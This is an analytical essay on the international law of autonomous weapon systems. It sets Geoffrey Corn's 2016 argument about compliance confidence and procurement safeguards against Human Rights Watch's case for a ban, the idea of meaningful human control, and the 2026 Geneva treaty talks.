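# Geoffrey Corn, the campaign to ban autonomous weapons, and meaningful human control

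## Who is arguing, and about what

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Lawyers, campaigners and governments have argued since 2012 about how international law should treat these weapons. Human Rights Watch, an international rights organisation, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental groups, want a treaty that prohibits some of them and restricts the rest. Geoffrey Corn is an American scholar of the law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law, which governs how war may be fought. He thinks an outright ban is unrealistic and would rely on testing, legal review and criminal responsibility. Many states want the law to require "meaningful human control", meaning that people know enough about each attack, and have enough influence over it, to judge it and answer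 for it.

The dispute is about whether a machine can comply with the law of armed conflict, when a person has to exercise judgment, and who is accountable for an attack that breaks the law. Diplomats have discussed it in Geneva since 2014. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years on an "instrument", but did not settle whether it will be legally binding.

### Corn and his 2016 chapter

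Corn served in the US Army for two decades, retired as a lieutenant colonel and then advised the Army on the law of war as a civilian. He has since taught law in Texas, first at South Texas College of Law Houston and later at Texas Tech University. The subtitle of a textbook he wrote with colleagues, *An Operational Approach*, describes his method well. He starts with a commander who has a mission, imperfect information and subordinates to protect, and works out how the law of war applies to that commander's decisions.

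In *Autonomous weapons systems*, a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume edited by Nehal Bhuta and others, Corn (2016) writes that humanitarian lawyers worry most about whether artificial intelligence can copy human judgment. From an operational point of view, he thinks it arguably matters more whether the machine can produce the tactical effect a commander wants while following the law as well as a soldier would.

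Corn's central comparison is between autonomous weapons and soldiers. He argues that soldiers are autonomous weapon systems too, because they reason for themselves in combat and no training can anticipate everything they will meet there. Nobody doubts that an army may lawfully use soldiers, and Corn attributes this to training and responsible command, which support a presumption that they will act within the law. He calls the degree of certainty about this before use "compliance confidence", and points out that it is never absolute, even with a human being. He thinks a state should field an autonomous weapon only once it has validated a level of confidence comparable to what it has in a soldier, or higher. If that condition guides the development of the weapons, he argues, it is unrealistic to demand or expect a total ban.

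Anderson (2014), in *Readings*, introduced a twenty-page working draft of the chapter to readers of the national security site Lawfare on 3 August 2014. The draft's title referred to the "legal consequences" of taking the man out of the loop, which by 2016 had been changed to "managing the inevitability" of doing so. Its abstract already contained the comparison with the soldier and a proposal to move legal responsibility towards the officials who procure the weapon. Kenneth Anderson, a law professor who has himself argued against a ban, welcomed Corn's frankness in treating victory, and the safety of one's own troops, as good reasons to develop new weapons. His one reservation was that Corn's scheme of accountability seemed to him to suit machines far more advanced than any then in prospect.

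Corn's position dates from 2016, when he wrote that, based on public information, the weapons he had in mind would not be available for armies to buy in the foreseeable future.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

People who write about these weapons often sort them by the human's place in the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only when a person orders that particular attack, as when a drone pilot approves each strike. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon carries out the whole sequence unsupervised.

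Weapons of this last sort are not new. Corn gives the example of the anti-personnel landmine, which goes off under pressure or movement, whoever is there. He also discusses the Phalanx, a shipboard system that fires automatically on incoming missiles, but with a human "on the loop", meaning that the crew monitors the system and can halt its fire. Neither weapon can tell a lawful target from an unlawful one. In the chapter, Corn is concerned with a more ambitious machine, one that would use artificial intelligence to replicate human reasoning. An argument about such a machine does not automatically apply to a cheap drone whose software matches shapes to a stored image of a tank.

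Governments have settled on the broader idea. In September 2026 a group of government experts in Geneva agreed to describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system", resulting in loss of life. This wording does not require humanlike reasoning. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari considers the description a mixed success. It depends on what the components can do together, and in a modern network the sensor that finds a target, the program that processes the data and the launcher that fires may change from one attack to the next. A sensor might count as part of a weapon merely because it could supply data for such an attack. States might then have to put it through the legal review of new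 weapons required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Sari finds it unclear whether the experts intended this.

### The rules an attacker must follow

Corn and the campaigners work from the same three rules of targeting. Distinction is the duty to attack only fighters and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to verify the target and reduce harm to civilians.

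Suppose a mortar crew is firing from the yard of a farmhouse while a family shelters inside. Under the rule of distinction, the other side may attack the crew but not the family. Even an attack aimed only at the crew may be unlawful, though. If a bomb large enough to destroy the mortar would probably bring down the house, the commander has to judge whether the family's deaths would be excessive for the sake of silencing one mortar. If so, the rule of proportionality forbids the attack. The rule of precautions requires the attacker, before firing, to check that the figures in the yard are a mortar crew and to look for a way of hitting them that spares the house, perhaps by using a smaller warhead or waiting until they move.

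### From a ban to a two-part treaty

Organised opposition to autonomous weapons dates from November 2012, when Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*. The report questioned whether fully autonomous weapons could comply with the law of armed conflict, and warned that there might be no one to hold accountable for what they did. It called on states to ban the development, production and use of such weapons before any army had them. In April 2013 Human Rights Watch and its allies launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to press for this ban.

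The Campaign has since changed its demand. A ban on every system that selects and attacks targets by itself would cover the Phalanx as well as the weapons that frighten people, and few governments would scrap their ships' missile defences. By 2019 the Campaign was proposing a treaty that would prohibit systems that people cannot meaningfully control and systems that target human beings, and would regulate the use of all the others.

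The Campaign's current language follows that plan. "The time is now to prohibit and regulate these weapons," its director, Nicole van Rooijen, told Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, insisting on a deadline and a legally binding instrument. Human Rights Watch also now emphasizes the treaty first. Its *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned days before the November conference that inaction would leave civilians dangerously exposed. Corn's chapter argued against the older demand, a prohibition of autonomous weapons as such, so some of his arguments do not apply to the treaty his opponents now want.

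The campaigners and the supporters of meaningful human control are overlapping but distinct groups. The phrase entered the debate in 2013 through Article 36, a British non-governmental group named after the treaty article on weapons reviews. The Campaign has adopted it, as has the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the law of armed conflict. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) appealed to states to preserve such control over the use of force. Nigeria's defence minister used the same words at a meeting in New York in September 2026.

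Supporting meaningful human control does not commit anyone to a ban on autonomous weapons. A control requirement restricts how people use a weapon rather than which types they may have, so a government can accept it and still buy autonomous weapons if its commanders can meet the requirement. The more strictly a treaty defines control, the more the requirement would rule out.

### The talks in Geneva

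This debate takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty with 128 parties. States add protocols to the treaty, each with rules for one kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers. They have adopted five so far, the latest in 2003. The parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop any proposal.

States held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons under the convention in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which began work in 2017. In 2023 they told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Dutch chair drafted a text and revised it session after session. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that in September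 2025, 42 countries declared the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and that more than 70 had done so a year later. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The decision on what to do with it fell to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November.

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a plan for negotiating a new protocol. Løvold reported that it would have given an expert group twenty-five days of meetings in 2027, with a draft due that year. The plan listed no specific prohibitions, and negotiators were to build on the experts' elements. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, then proposed a slower version that ran to 2028. The Campaign insisted on the one-year timetable and, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks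 to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, said in advance that a mandate for anything less than a protocol would be "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject".

Counts of the states that want a binding treaty vary. In October the commonly cited figure was 130, from Automated Decision Research, the Campaign's monitoring arm. That is more than the number of parties to the convention, several of which oppose a treaty, so it must include states outside it. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the number at 98, and Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report, put the supporters of binding rules at around 100. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, cites a Swiss press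 report that nearly 100 countries favour negotiating a binding *ban*. The word "ban" is too strong, given how little the seven states' plan said about prohibitions.

A much larger majority, 163 states to 5 with 9 abstentions, had voted in a UN General Assembly committee on 29 October for negotiations on "an instrument". An instrument can be a treaty or voluntary guidelines, which helps to explain the size of the vote. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

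Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and much of the week's bargaining took place in closed informal sessions. Citing other news reports, Stanciuc (2026) writes in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two European diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a hybrid document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. So opposition extended beyond the two powers that campaigners usually name, and some of the states in between would accept rules without committing to a treaty.

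*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the last night. Magnus Løvold writes for a newsletter of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. He writes that supporters of a treaty first gave up the word "protocol", then accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the draft on the screen still included the words "negotiate" and "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and by half past three both were gone. The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, confirmed part of this in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026), saying that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate".

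Before dawn on 21 November, the parties adopted a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapon systems under international humanitarian law. An expert group is to report in 2028. The decision neither mentions nor excludes a legally binding instrument. Thöni expects the work to determine which weapons the law can forbid and which it can only regulate, so he still sees the idea of a two-part treaty in the mandate, although the wording for it was dropped from the text.

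Switzerland's foreign ministry welcomed the new mandate as a significant step forward. The Campaign called it "watered-down", Human Rights Watch called the outcome disappointing, and ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The new mandate is a small advance, because it calls for an instrument, whereas the 2023 mandate called only for elements of one. But any party can still block the result in 2028, and Russia and the United States have given no sign of wanting a binding instrument.

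Some observers and former military officers now suggest leaving the convention and its consensus rule behind, as states did to ban anti-personnel landmines. When the convention produced only restrictions on these mines in 1996, governments that wanted a complete ban negotiated one elsewhere and opened it for signature the following year. The United States did not join, preferring to keep its mines under the convention's restrictions. According to Corn, it still saw military value in the weapon, so long as technology and limits on where armies may lay mines kept the danger to civilians down.

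## Whether a machine can obey the law of war, and whether to ban it

Human Rights Watch and Corn agree that nobody should field a weapon that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict. In 2012 Human Rights Watch argued that fully autonomous weapons would never comply, and that letting machines kill was objectionable in any case. Corn thinks such weapons might comply one day, and that states could then lawfully use them.

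### The argument of *Losing Humanity*

The legal argument in Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) starts from the rule of distinction, which requires soldiers to distinguish combatants from civilians. Many of today's fighters wear no uniform, so soldiers have to identify them by their conduct, and the same conduct can be hostile or harmless depending on intent. Human Rights Watch imagines two children playing with toy guns near a soldier while their frightened mother runs after them, yelling at them to stop. A soldier can recognise the mother's fear and the children's game, but a machine might register one person running towards it and two more carrying weapons. Human Rights Watch thinks no technical fix could solve this problem, because people read others' intentions partly through their own emotions, which machines lack.

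That last step is the weakest in the argument. The rule of distinction requires the attacker to classify the mother correctly but does not prescribe how. A machine might learn to recognize frightened parents without feeling anything itself. Experiments, rather than a theory of emotion, would have to show whether it could do this reliably in an unfamiliar street. Human Rights Watch makes a stronger case with its practical worries that sensors may be too poor for the job and that insurgents could fool the machine by hiding their weapons.

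Proportionality raises a different problem. The US Air Force calls it "an inherently subjective determination" that commanders resolve case by case, and programmers cannot foresee every case. Suppose an autonomous aircraft finds an enemy leader in a city. Cars come and go, and a school bus may turn into the street. The leader's military importance may also change from week to week. The aircraft would have to keep revising its estimates of the civilian harm and the military advantage, then decide whether the harm was excessive compared with the advantage.

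The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software meant to make a machine obey the law of war. It would first check an attack against fixed prohibitions, then use an algorithm to weigh the attack's military value against the likely damage to civilians. Human Rights Watch replied that the legal test requires more than balancing quantities, because it relies on the common sense and good faith of a reasonable commander. Arkin thought it was too early to say whether the governor would work.

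Human Rights Watch also argued that soldiers can show compassion beyond what the law requires. A soldier may lawfully shoot a child who points a gun at him, but he might think of his own children and try to capture the child instead. Troops might also refuse a dictator's order to fire on their own people, whereas machines would obey. Human Rights Watch accepted that machines would be free of the fear and rage that lead some soldiers to kill civilians. It still judged the loss of compassion more important, though it had no figures on how often soldiers spare people out of mercy or kill them in anger.

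The last part of the case rests on the Martens clause, which dates from the Hague Convention of 1899 and now also appears in Additional Protocol I. Where no treaty covers a situation, the clause keeps people under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch argued that many people find the idea of machines killing on their own shocking, and that states should consider this when they review new weapons. It cited a survey that Arkin had helped to run, in which more than half of the participants found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take life. Arkin warned that the sample was too small to treat the results as a measurement. Lawyers also disagree about whether the clause can forbid anything by itself. Human Rights Watch wrote in its summary that the weapons "would likely contravene" the clause, but in its legal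 chapter it wrote only that they "might".

Human Rights Watch considered the possibility that artificial intelligence might one day reason as well as a person. It answered that scientists might never achieve this, and that armies would probably field the weapons before anyone knew whether it was possible, because robotics was advancing faster than artificial intelligence. It added that even a machine that could reason would be unable to understand people or show them mercy.

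### The soldier as an autonomous weapon

Corn's chapter is about this hypothetical machine. He cites *Losing Humanity* only in a footnote, so his reply to it is mostly indirect. Extending his comparison with soldiers, he argues that if training and command give enough confidence in soldiers to make using them lawful, then using a machine that justified as much confidence would be lawful too.

This follows only if such confidence is all that makes it lawful to use soldiers, and Corn's own account of responsible command suggests it is not. The law grants the right to fight to members of forces that have an accountable commander and a system of discipline. Commanders keep shaping their soldiers after basic training by drilling them, setting an example and punishing misconduct. Corn admits that none of this would work on a machine, whose judgment the commander in the field would have to take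 "on faith". He compares the machine to a replacement soldier who goes straight from basic training into battle, but concedes that even this recruit would pick up something from the unit.

So the analogy fails at the mechanism that Corn credits with keeping soldiers within the law. He knows this, and it is one of his two reasons for demanding more confidence in a machine than in a soldier before anyone fields it. The other is that people hide their flaws. He mentions Robert Bales, the American staff sergeant who massacred Afghan villagers in 2012, and expects that experts could debug software until they were more certain of it than anyone can be of a person. That expectation looks optimistic for systems that learn from data. According to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), engineers may be unable to tell where a failure in such a system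 began.

Once a machine had passed, Corn would let it kill on the same terms as a soldier. In war, soldiers may attack enemy fighters on sight, without waiting for a threatening move, unless the fighters are *hors de combat* (out of the fight, for example through surrender or wounds). One reason for this rule is that a soldier who hesitates may die. Corn grants that this reason does not apply to a machine, but he thinks the rule also serves to keep the enemy under pressure, and that the enemy would gain an "unjustified windfall" if machines always had to attempt a capture first. He does want the machine to recognise when a person is out of the fight and when to offer a chance to surrender, so that a commander can order restraint where the mission calls for it.

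Human Rights Watch doubted that a machine could manage the first of these. After shooting an intruder once, a sentry robot has to work out whether he is badly wounded, slightly wounded, faking an injury or merely knocked over by the blast. If it gets this wrong, it may shoot a helpless man again.

### Proportionality at close quarters

Corn argues that how hard it is for a machine to comply with the proportionality rule depends on where and how an army uses it. Where there are few or no civilians, the rule hardly matters. In a town, a machine that replaced infantry would need to tell fighters from civilians in a split second, but it would not necessarily need to make sophisticated proportionality calculations, because soldiers in close combat do not make them either. They judge quickly and concentrate on whether the person in front of them is a lawful target. Staff officers planning an air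 strike have time to deliberate, and the law requires more of them. Corn sees "no reason to demand more" of the machine than of the soldier it replaces.

This is consistent with his demand for higher confidence, because he wants more certainty that a machine will meet the same standard as a soldier, not a stricter standard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that trained soldiers act lawfully in 95 out of 100 encounters at close quarters. Corn would want a machine to do better, perhaps to act lawfully in 99. But in each encounter he would judge the machine as he judges the soldier, by whether it made a sound quick decision.

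It is less clear that the standard should stay there. Soldiers get some latitude because they have seconds to decide and may be killed while they think. A machine has no life to protect and may be able to process far more information in that time. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible, and more may be feasible for a machine. Corn says it would be "ideal" if artificial intelligence improved judgments of proportionality, but he does not require it to.

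His example also does not answer Human Rights Watch's strongest case. The aircraft hunting a leader through a city is making a planned strike, for which Corn himself expects careful deliberation. Distinction is hardest in close combat among civilians, which is Corn's scenario. The mother running after her children belongs there, and a machine that could not understand her would fail at distinction before it had to judge proportionality.

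### A prohibition with a condition

Corn then concedes that artificial intelligence with this kind of judgment "may well be impossible", and that if it is, no military or civilian leader may authorise the weapon. Elsewhere he adds that nobody may field it without a reliable way of checking that it meets the requirements. His position therefore forbids the weapon's use until someone builds a machine that can comply and shows that it does.

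The ban advocates also put the burden of proof on those who want the weapons. Steve Goose, then head of Human Rights Watch's arms division, explained their reasoning in *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a 2014 article in Ethik und Militär. He granted that no one could prove a technical solution impossible, but said that no one could prove it possible either. Under the precautionary principle, he argued, those who want to do something that may be harmful must show that it is safe.

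Corn's prohibition covers only the fielding of a weapon, so a state may keep developing one. It ends when the evidence is good enough, and the state that wants the weapon decides when that is. The ban that Human Rights Watch demanded in 2012 also covered development and production, and would have remained in force however well the machines performed. Corn acknowledges a risk that development will outpace the legal checks. Human Rights Watch now reports that armies are adopting military artificial intelligence faster than they can test it.

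A permanent ban could also lead to more civilian deaths. *Out of the Loop* (2013), by Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, who both taught at the US Naval War College, was one of the first replies to *Losing Humanity*. Schmitt and Thurnher warned that a ban based on speculation could rule out weapons that would harm fewer civilians than existing ones. They also called a ban premature because no fully autonomous weapon had got past the design stage. That second objection is now dated, since Human Rights Watch's 2026 briefing lists two drones, Ukraine's Saker Scout and Russia's Zala Lancet, among autonomous weapons that use artificial intelligence for critical functions. The first still applies, and anyone who wants a permanent ban has to explain why it would be right to give up a machine that harmed fewer civilians than soldiers do.

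### Would killing by machine be wrong even if it were lawful?

In *Programmed to Obey* (2025), the Israeli law professors Shany and Shereshevsky accept for the sake of argument that machines may be more precise than soldiers and better at following the law. They still object to the machines because the law of armed conflict permits soldiers to attack enemy fighters but never obliges them to, so a soldier can always let one go.

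Shany and Shereshevsky take their main example from George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War. Orwell once saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. He could legally have shot the man but did not, partly because someone holding up his trousers seemed to him a fellow creature and no longer a "Fascist". A machine that attacked every lawful target would have killed the soldier. They fear a war in which armies always kill everyone the law allows them to kill.

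They link this to human dignity. People need to believe that human choices still shape what happens to them, and a soldier facing another human can hope to be spared, out of pity or on a whim. This makes the argument harder to rebut than the argument from compassion, which critics answer by noting that soldiers also feel hatred. Shany and Shereshevsky conclude that a person should be able to intervene in each decision to attack. They find some support for this requirement in the Martens clause and more in human rights law, but no explicit rule.

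They state two limits to the objection. If machines greatly reduced the suffering in war, that might outweigh it. Engineers might also weaken it by building machines that sometimes held their fire when the law allowed them to shoot. Long-range warfare poses a further difficulty. An artilleryman who fires at map coordinates cannot see the people he is firing at. He is free to refuse, but nothing in front of him would move him to do so. The argument is therefore most persuasive for infantry fighting and much less so for missiles.

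Very little in Corn's chapter answers it. He concludes that if a weapon could reason like a soldier there would be "no normative infirmity" in using it, which assumes that compliance with the law settles the moral question. He quotes the Red Cross on people's "deep discomfort" with machines making life-and-death decisions, but only in a footnote, and he never mentions the Martens clause. His machine would offer an enemy the chance to surrender when that helped the mission, but Orwell's restraint did nothing for his mission. Corn could have replied that the commander remains free not to send the machine, but that freedom would not have helped the man on the trench once the machine was there.

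### Could a ban work?

Corn also argues against a ban on practical grounds, without relying on the soldier analogy. He thinks autonomous weapons are very likely because manufacturers stand to make immense profits, political leaders want to avoid casualties, and governments want to respond to a crisis before it grows. Schmitt and Thurnher add military reasons. A single remotely piloted Predator drone may need at least fifty-five people to operate it, an enemy can jam the link to the pilot, and future combat may move too fast for human operators.

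Corn also worries that a ban could weaken respect for the law among the soldiers who have to apply it. If the law forbids weapons that make military sense and can comply with the existing rules, he argues, soldiers may come to regard it as a fiction, or pretend to accept it while looking for ways around it. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, on whose work Corn draws, doubted that a prohibition would bind the right states. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems: Recent Events and a Response* (2013), they predicted that even a moratorium would attract the states with the least invested in these weapons rather than those with the most.

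Campaigners answer by pointing to earlier treaties. Their best precedent is the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, adopted under the same convention that now hosts the talks on autonomous weapons. According to Goose, the United States and China had prototypes but never fielded them, and the United States at first opposed a ban. Governments later accepted that the lasers would cause unnecessary suffering and that their own forces would be safer if nobody had them. The protocol shows that states can give up a weapon before they deploy it, even one that a major power wanted to keep.

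Goose also argued that a ban stigmatises a weapon, so that even states outside the treaty avoid it for fear of condemnation. He had in mind the treaties on anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008). Verity Coyle, a deputy director at Human Rights Watch, likewise said in Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* that major military powers "eventually abide by" such norms. Goose thought restrictions would be weaker than a ban because armies that owned the weapons would be tempted to use them in places and for purposes that the rules did not allow.

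These precedents show that military demand does not always defeat a ban, but they give less reason to expect a successful ban on autonomous weapons. A blinding laser does one thing, and armies could manage without it, whereas engineers can add autonomy to almost any drone or missile. The United States never joined the mine or cluster munition treaties, and in November 2026 it and Russia resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons. Corn's warning about respect for the law applies much less to the treaty that campaigners now propose, which would leave many autonomous weapons legal.

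### Two forecasts, ten years on

Corn predicted in 2016 that attempts to build a weapon with humanlike reasoning would almost inevitably gain momentum. Spending on autonomous weapons in general has grown since then. The Pentagon created a Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in 2025 to speed up drone purchases. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the group received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026 and that the Pentagon requested up to $54.6 billion for 2027, about 240 times as much. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) put the total request for drones and defences against them at $75 billion.

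These figures overstate the demand for autonomy. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the group's money would cover all unmanned systems, including training and maintenance, and that the request combined their oversight for the first time. Some of the increase therefore reflects a change in who manages the money. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still asking Congress in October for $50 billion through a special budget procedure. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommended extra money for drones, among other priorities, but warned against relying on "one-time infusions of cash".

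The Pentagon is also creating an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later, officials were setting deadlines to establish it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Common Dreams reports that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, lost a $200 million Pentagon contract after it refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

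So Corn was right that armies would want weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. But his legal argument requires a machine with the judgment of a trained soldier, and this spending doesn't show that anyone is close to building one.

Corn also predicted that commanders might not want such a machine. Under the US Army's principle of mission command, a commander tells subordinates the purpose of an operation and the result it should achieve, then lets them decide how to achieve it as circumstances change. This works only if the commander trusts their judgment, and that trust comes from training and serving together. A commander cannot build it with a machine whose reasoning was fixed before it arrived. Corn thought this might prove the "Achilles heel" of autonomous weapons, and that opponents of the weapons might be pleasantly surprised by how little enthusiasm officers showed.

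There is some evidence of such reluctance. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that an enemy was approaching, so he authorised his men to fire. They hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks artificial intelligence might have caught the contradictions in his information. He still wants a person to make the decision in ground combat, because a machine calculates probabilities and cannot judge what a figure in a window is doing. This is a serious objection to Corn's choice of close combat as the place where a machine could stand in for a soldier, although in Ramos's own case a person with good information got it wrong.

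Ramos is one former officer, and his reason has more to do with the machine's lack of judgment than with the trust that mission command requires. He also accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. Hegseth's enthusiasm is not conclusive either, since he is a civilian official and mostly wants to buy drones. A commander can launch a drone much as he would fire a missile, without trusting it to interpret his intentions. Corn's forecast was about machines that would replace a sergeant or a lieutenant, and no army has yet had to decide whether it wants one.

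## When human judgment must be exercised

A legal review before purchase does little to determine whether most weapons will kill civilians. Lawyers may approve a rifle, but soldiers later decide when, where and at whom to fire it. Corn argues that a field commander has much less control over a truly autonomous weapon. The commander still decides whether to launch it, within limits that others have set, but has almost no influence over how it reasons afterwards. Corn therefore calls procurement "the decisive point", because the judgments that matter most for civilians are made when engineers design the weapon and officials decide to buy it.

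Supporters of meaningful human control want the decisive judgment to remain with a person on the battlefield who knows about the particular attack. They accept that design and testing matter but don't think good design can replace that person.

### Corn's three safeguards

Corn begins with a precise statement of the weapon's "task and purpose", a format he takes from army orders. A unit's task might be to breach an obstacle, and its purpose to let friendly troops advance. An autonomous weapon's task might be to attack enemy ground forces in a populated area, and its purpose to subdue them without endangering friendly soldiers. Lawyers can then ask what could go wrong in that setting, and engineers can build in protection against it. The statement also limits the weapon's use, so commanders know where they may not send it. Corn compares this to how armies try not to send units trained for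 high-intensity combat on peacekeeping missions.

His second safeguard is a set of national compliance standards that every autonomous weapon must meet before any unit receives it. Meeting them must give an army more confidence in the weapon than it has in a soldier who has finished training. Corn doesn't ask for zero risk, but he gives no figure for the risk he would accept. He also treats how to check a weapon against the standards as beyond the scope of his chapter, which is a large gap because the rest of his scheme depends on that check.

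The third safeguard is the weapons review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances", but gives little guidance on how to do so. The United States, which is not a party to the protocol, began such reviews two years before states adopted it in 1977. Corn writes that very few states have a robust programme, and suggests that countries buying arms abroad may have assumed the producer had already checked the weapons. He would require any state that wants autonomous weapons to set up a formal programme, staffed by lawyers who know the law of armed conflict well and have had the chance to study the artificial intelligence in depth. Engineers would have to explain the system in terms a lawyer can criticise.

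All of this happens before the weapon reaches a unit. Corn does not discuss what should follow when a software update, or learning in the field, makes the weapon substantially different from the one the lawyers reviewed.

### Control over each attack

Corn's chapter never uses the phrase "meaningful human control", so any comparison with it is an inference from what he says about commanders. The phrase comes from a 2013 paper on UK government policy by the British group Article 36. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) summarise that paper's three requirements in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*. The people responsible for an attack need adequate information about the target area, the mission, the weapon's effects and why each target was suggested. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for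 the outcome.

Roff, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper written with Richard Moyes of Article 36, develops these requirements into a longer list:

- The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent, so that a user can find out why it did what it did.
- The user must have accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the place where it will operate.
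- A person must act while that information is still relevant, and timely intervention must remain possible.
- People must be accountable to a certain standard.

Corn would accept much of Roff and Moyes's position. Like him, they want control built in during design and purchase, and they say that commanders have less control over the outcome as a weapon becomes less predictable, its surroundings more complex, and its mission longer or wider. They disagree with him about the level at which people must exercise control. In their view, a person must apply legal judgment to every attack, at the tactical level, so a general's approval of a campaign does not count as control over the attacks within it. They also say that a weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a person orders it to.

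Roff and Moyes derive this from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which addresses the duty of precaution to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They reason that those people must be human and must use their judgment for each attack. This inference is plausible, but it does not necessarily follow. Corn could reply that a commander who launches an autonomous weapon has planned and decided upon an attack, and that the article does not specify how much of the execution he may leave to the machine. The law also does not define where one attack ends and the next begins. Roff and Moyes admit this, and they want an explicit rule partly because they fear that armies will otherwise stretch the word "attack" to cover everything a weapon does in a day over a whole region.

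Roff and Moyes also criticize the 2014 draft of Corn's chapter, in which he wrote that an autonomous weapon should be subordinate to responsible command, as a soldier is. They object that he does not establish how anyone could subordinate a machine in that way, since it is neither a moral nor a legal agent. Corn's answer is technical validation, which can show that a machine stays within its limits but cannot make it answerable to its commander.

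In 2016 campaigners still wanted the requirement for meaningful human control to work as a ban. Human Rights Watch argued in *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* that people should control individual attacks, not only overall operations, and that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons could guarantee this. It thought that a person in control would bring empathy and practical judgment to the decision and could be punished for a crime.

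Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, set a looser test. People must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon, and must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful. Engineers must design and test the weapon for effective control, and the army must train its operators. Horowitz and Scharre reject stricter definitions because ordinary weapons would fail them. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who oppose autonomous weapons, wanted commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness" and a means of calling off an attack quickly, which even a sling does not allow once the stone is released.

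Horowitz and Scharre also ask whether meaningful human control adds anything to the law. Some supporters of the idea see it as a way to design and use weapons so that armies can obey the existing rules. Others would forbid a weapon that lacked such control even if it met every existing rule. Corn could accept the first view with few changes, but his argument rules out the second.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

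The United States has its own formula, "appropriate levels of human judgment." The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires designers to leave commanders and operators room for such judgment when they use force. It replaced a 2012 version but kept this central sentence. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the new text missed a chance to clear up the old one's ambiguity.

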